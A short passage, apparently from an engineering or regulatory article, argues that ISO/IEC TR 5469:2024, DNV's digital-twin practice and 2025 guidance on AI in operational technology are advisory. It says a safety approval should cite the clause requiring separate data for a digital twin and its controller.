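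An engineer can't fill in this statement by citing a standard. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, which sets no requirements of its own. Simethy and colleagues cite it to support making AI systems explainable, but a fully explainable twin can still share every row of its data with the controller. The classification society DNV's recommended practice on digital twins and government agencies' 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology are also advisory, unless a contract or regulator makes them binding. An approval that relies on any of these documents for independence should name the clause that requires separate data for the twin and the controller, and list the data that meet it.
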